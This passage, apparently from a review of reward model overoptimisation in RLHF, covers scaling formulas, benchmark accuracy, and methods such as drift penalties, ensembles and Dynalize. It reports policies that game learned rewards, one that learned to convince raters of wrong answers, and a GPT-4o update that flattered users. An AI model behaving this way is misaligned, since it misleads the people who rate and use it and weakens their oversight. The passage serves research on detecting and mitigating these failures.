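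They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used

d = √KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of 5.9 and a distance of 2.4.

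With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and its training data. A larger a makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

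At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning, that means a − b × log d − b = 0, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

and the gold score there is b × d. Suppose that a is 0.5 and b is 0.2. The peak is then at e^1.5, or 4.48, with a gold score of 0.90. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, so the table assumes a rise of 0.6 per unit of distance.

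| Distance d | KL | Proxy reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 2.69 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.80 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 144 | 7.20 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 256 | 9.60 | −0.87 |

Between distances of 4.48 and 12, the proxy reward more than doubles while the gold score falls almost to the level of the untrained policy. A developer who watches only the proxy reward cannot tell when to stop. The timing need not be exact, however, because the gold score stays within 0.06 of its maximum between distances of 3 and 6.

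Larger proxy models had a smaller b and about the same a. If b were 0.15 in the example, the gold score would peak at a distance of 10.3 instead of 4.48, and its maximum would rise from 0.90 to 1.55. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

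Random scoring error cannot explain the fall by itself, since in the invented translation example it only made the improvement look larger. Gao and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, the true score always rises with the proxy score. They attribute most of the fall to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra words have stopped helping.

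They also show what best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" when it used a proxy with 12 million parameters. From ten responses, it chose "A sponge" (proxy reward 0.23, gold score 0.48). From 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). From 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55).

The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. Its scores only stand in for human ratings, and any error it shares with the proxy counts as a success in this experiment. Real human ratings could start to fall earlier than the formulas predict. The test by Stiennon and colleagues used human raters and found the same general shape, but it produced too little data to check the formulas.

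### What later work has changed

DPO still overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced gold scores with GPT-4's choices between the policies' answers and human ones. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well for DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the win rate at a given distance but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

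Much larger policies have the same problem. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for counselling and for creative writing (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). In both cases, the reward kept rising after scores on a separate quality test had started to fall.

For mathematics and code, developers have largely switched to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct or the code passes its tests. This allows training to continue for much longer. Short stories and counselling sessions have no such test, so learned preferences are still useful for them.

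### Accuracy and the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by how accurately it picks the better response in a test set. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether that accuracy predicts how well the model works in use. In most of their benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent on those items.

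A reward model's benchmark score was a good guide to how well it worked in best-of-n sampling. When 113 reward models each chose from 16 responses to every test question, the quality of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. The score was less informative for reinforcement learning with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 could raise this to about 60, with no clear advantage for the more accurate ones.

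Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse than that. Performance dropped when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Best-of-16 is a milder test because it selects from the starting policy's ordinary responses and reaches a distance of only about 1.4 from that policy. But Malik and colleagues reported the best point in each PPO run, which hides any later decline and may make the reward models look more alike than they are.

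Benchmarks also differ in how well they predict a reward model's usefulness in training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models by training a policy with each. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the policies' performance. Results on the study's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60 per cent, perhaps because that benchmark was closer to the policies' tasks.

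*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before choosing a response. Their accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark correlated at only 0.366 with the performance of the policies trained with them, while a score that also checked the rationale correlated at 0.947. However, all the reward models had accuracies between 73 and 76 per cent, and a range that narrow tends to weaken correlations. The result shows that accuracy cannot separate reward models of similar strength, but a much less accurate model might still train a worse policy.

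Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason for the loose connection. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, and A is truly the worst and C the best.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Accuracy on pairs | Variance |
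|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.00007 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 67% | 0.127 |

The first reward model orders every pair correctly but scores C only slightly higher than A. The second gets one pair wrong but gives A a clearly lower score. Razin and colleagues prove that, all else being equal, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. This lower bound is about 12 times as long for the first model as for the second.

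Developers usually rescale rewards, which would solve the problem in this example if the policy wrote only these three answers. But a reward model may give widely spaced scores to responses in general and nearly identical scores to the responses a particular policy writes, so the best reward model depends on the policy.

The proof that a less accurate reward model can train a policy better assumes a policy far simpler than a real language model, in which every possible response has its own adjustable probability. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the result. In some, a proxy reward with higher variance trained the policy better than the true reward did. High variance does not prevent overoptimisation, though, because a policy would learn errors faster from wrong rewards that are clearly separated.

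### When people approve of worse answers

So far, human approval has been the standard that reward models fail to match, but approval can also rise without the answers improving. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. The raters had three to ten minutes for each, and the researchers knew the correct answers.

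After training on human preferences, the model was better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the passages and 18.3 per cent for the programs. Unlike Hosking and colleagues, the researchers had not told the model to sound convincing.

More time would probably have helped the raters, but people who label training data also have limited time. Collecting new ratings from the same people would not reveal the problem, because the policy has learned to get their approval. Researchers need a separate standard, such as known answers or much more careful checking.

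A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

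The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the company's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up ratings. It does show that measuring user approval before the release did not reveal the sycophancy.

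### Drift penalties, ensembles, rubrics and new data

The standard protection against overoptimisation is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. In the numerical example, a stronger penalty could keep the policy near the peak of 0.90 but could not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

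*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly corrects the reward model as the policy's output changes. Tuning the drift penalty improved the gold score, but correcting the reward model produced a higher score than the best penalty and more improvement for the same drift. Most of these experiments also used a gold reward model instead of people.

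Another option is to combine the scores of several reward models, as with translation metrics. Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles do not eliminate it, because the models in them often make the same errors.

Developers can also replace the reward model with a rubric, a written list of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. A rubric makes clear what earns the reward, but it leaves out anything its writers did not think of. People can also disagree about how to apply the criteria. Baldo and colleagues also cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate chatbot responses, even with a shared rubric.

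New human data addresses the cause more directly, because raters can judge the strange text that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds of training, each with a new reward model:

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

In the example, four rounds would raise the gold score at a distance of 4.48 from 0.90 to 2.14. The formula assumes a and b stay the same in every round, which is probably too optimistic if the remaining errors become harder to find. It also assumes sound labels, which the 2019 summarisation experiment lacked.

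### Correcting one bias at the expense of another

If the policy exploits a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, the obvious remedy is to remove that bias from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues show that this can make other faults worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model from the Skywork series and subtracted a penalty for length:

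corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with each value.

| | No length penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

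The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on the quiz. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only length and multiple-choice questions would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and quiz accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

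Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from length to confidence, since reward models tend to favour confident answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy drops phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to save tokens. One could test this by applying the same length penalty with a reward model that has no preference for confidence. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the 15-point fall in quiz accuracy, which is much larger than the rise in confidence.

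Length may also be connected with flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although they found no significant change in sycophancy when they tested policies trained with one.

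They also retested a published method for removing length bias, using five reward models. When they pooled responses to all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of these correlated more strongly with length than before. For one reward model, choosing the best of several answers by the corrected reward lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 3.6 points.

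A benchmark of existing responses cannot reliably detect such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that have the same benchmark data, reward model, correction and true quality scores and differ only in the starting policy. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with side effects in the second, moves the bias to a different feature in the third, and goes too far in the fourth. Any score based only on the benchmark data is identical in all four. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

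As a remedy, one paper proposes optimising a policy with the corrected reward, then measuring the policy's quality and several other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that the paper surveyed reported all the evidence needed. The proposed test still covers only the features that somebody chooses to measure.

### Penalties added during training

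Baldo and colleagues look for new faults while the policy is still training. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five steps and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

reward = r − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

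where r is the reward model's score. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

For each of two tasks, the team trained one policy with Dynalize and one without it. They measured quality with benchmarks scored by LLM judges, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for creative writing. The last two columns give averages from the final part of training.

| Task | Training | Best quality score | Quality at the end | Reward at the end |
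|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The policy with the lower reward wrote better text in both tasks by these measures. Much of the final difference comes from the higher-reward policy's decline, which a developer could have avoided by stopping training at the right moment. Dynalize's final score was still higher than that policy's best score, by 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in creative writing.

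The penalties show how the stories went wrong. The first one, added at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds profound but is circular or contradictory, as when one character says "I want to die" and another replies "You are dead". Three more, at steps 25, 30 and 45, were for stories padded with repeated confrontations and epilogues. Others were for villains converted by a short speech and for twists that turned a character's guilt into secret heroism. Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

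Many of these habits would be harmless in a single text. A counselling reply can reasonably start with "Okay", but about 60 per cent of replies did so after training on the reward model alone. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect this repetition, but giving it the policy's earlier replies in a simulated conversation did not prevent the decline in quality.

No people rated the results. In creative writing, the judge was GLM 5.2, which had also proposed the penalties, so it may have scored stories higher just because they lacked the faults it had named. This is less of a concern in counselling, where two other language models scored the same conversations, and their scores also declined without Dynalize and were better with it.

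Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They used the faults they had found to build about 15,000 new preference pairs, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.61 per cent, compared with 78.48 per cent for the old one. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then declined, and most of the faults Dynalize found this time were different. The first run had produced several penalties for long-winded replies, while the new list included a penalty for abrupt replies such as "Night."
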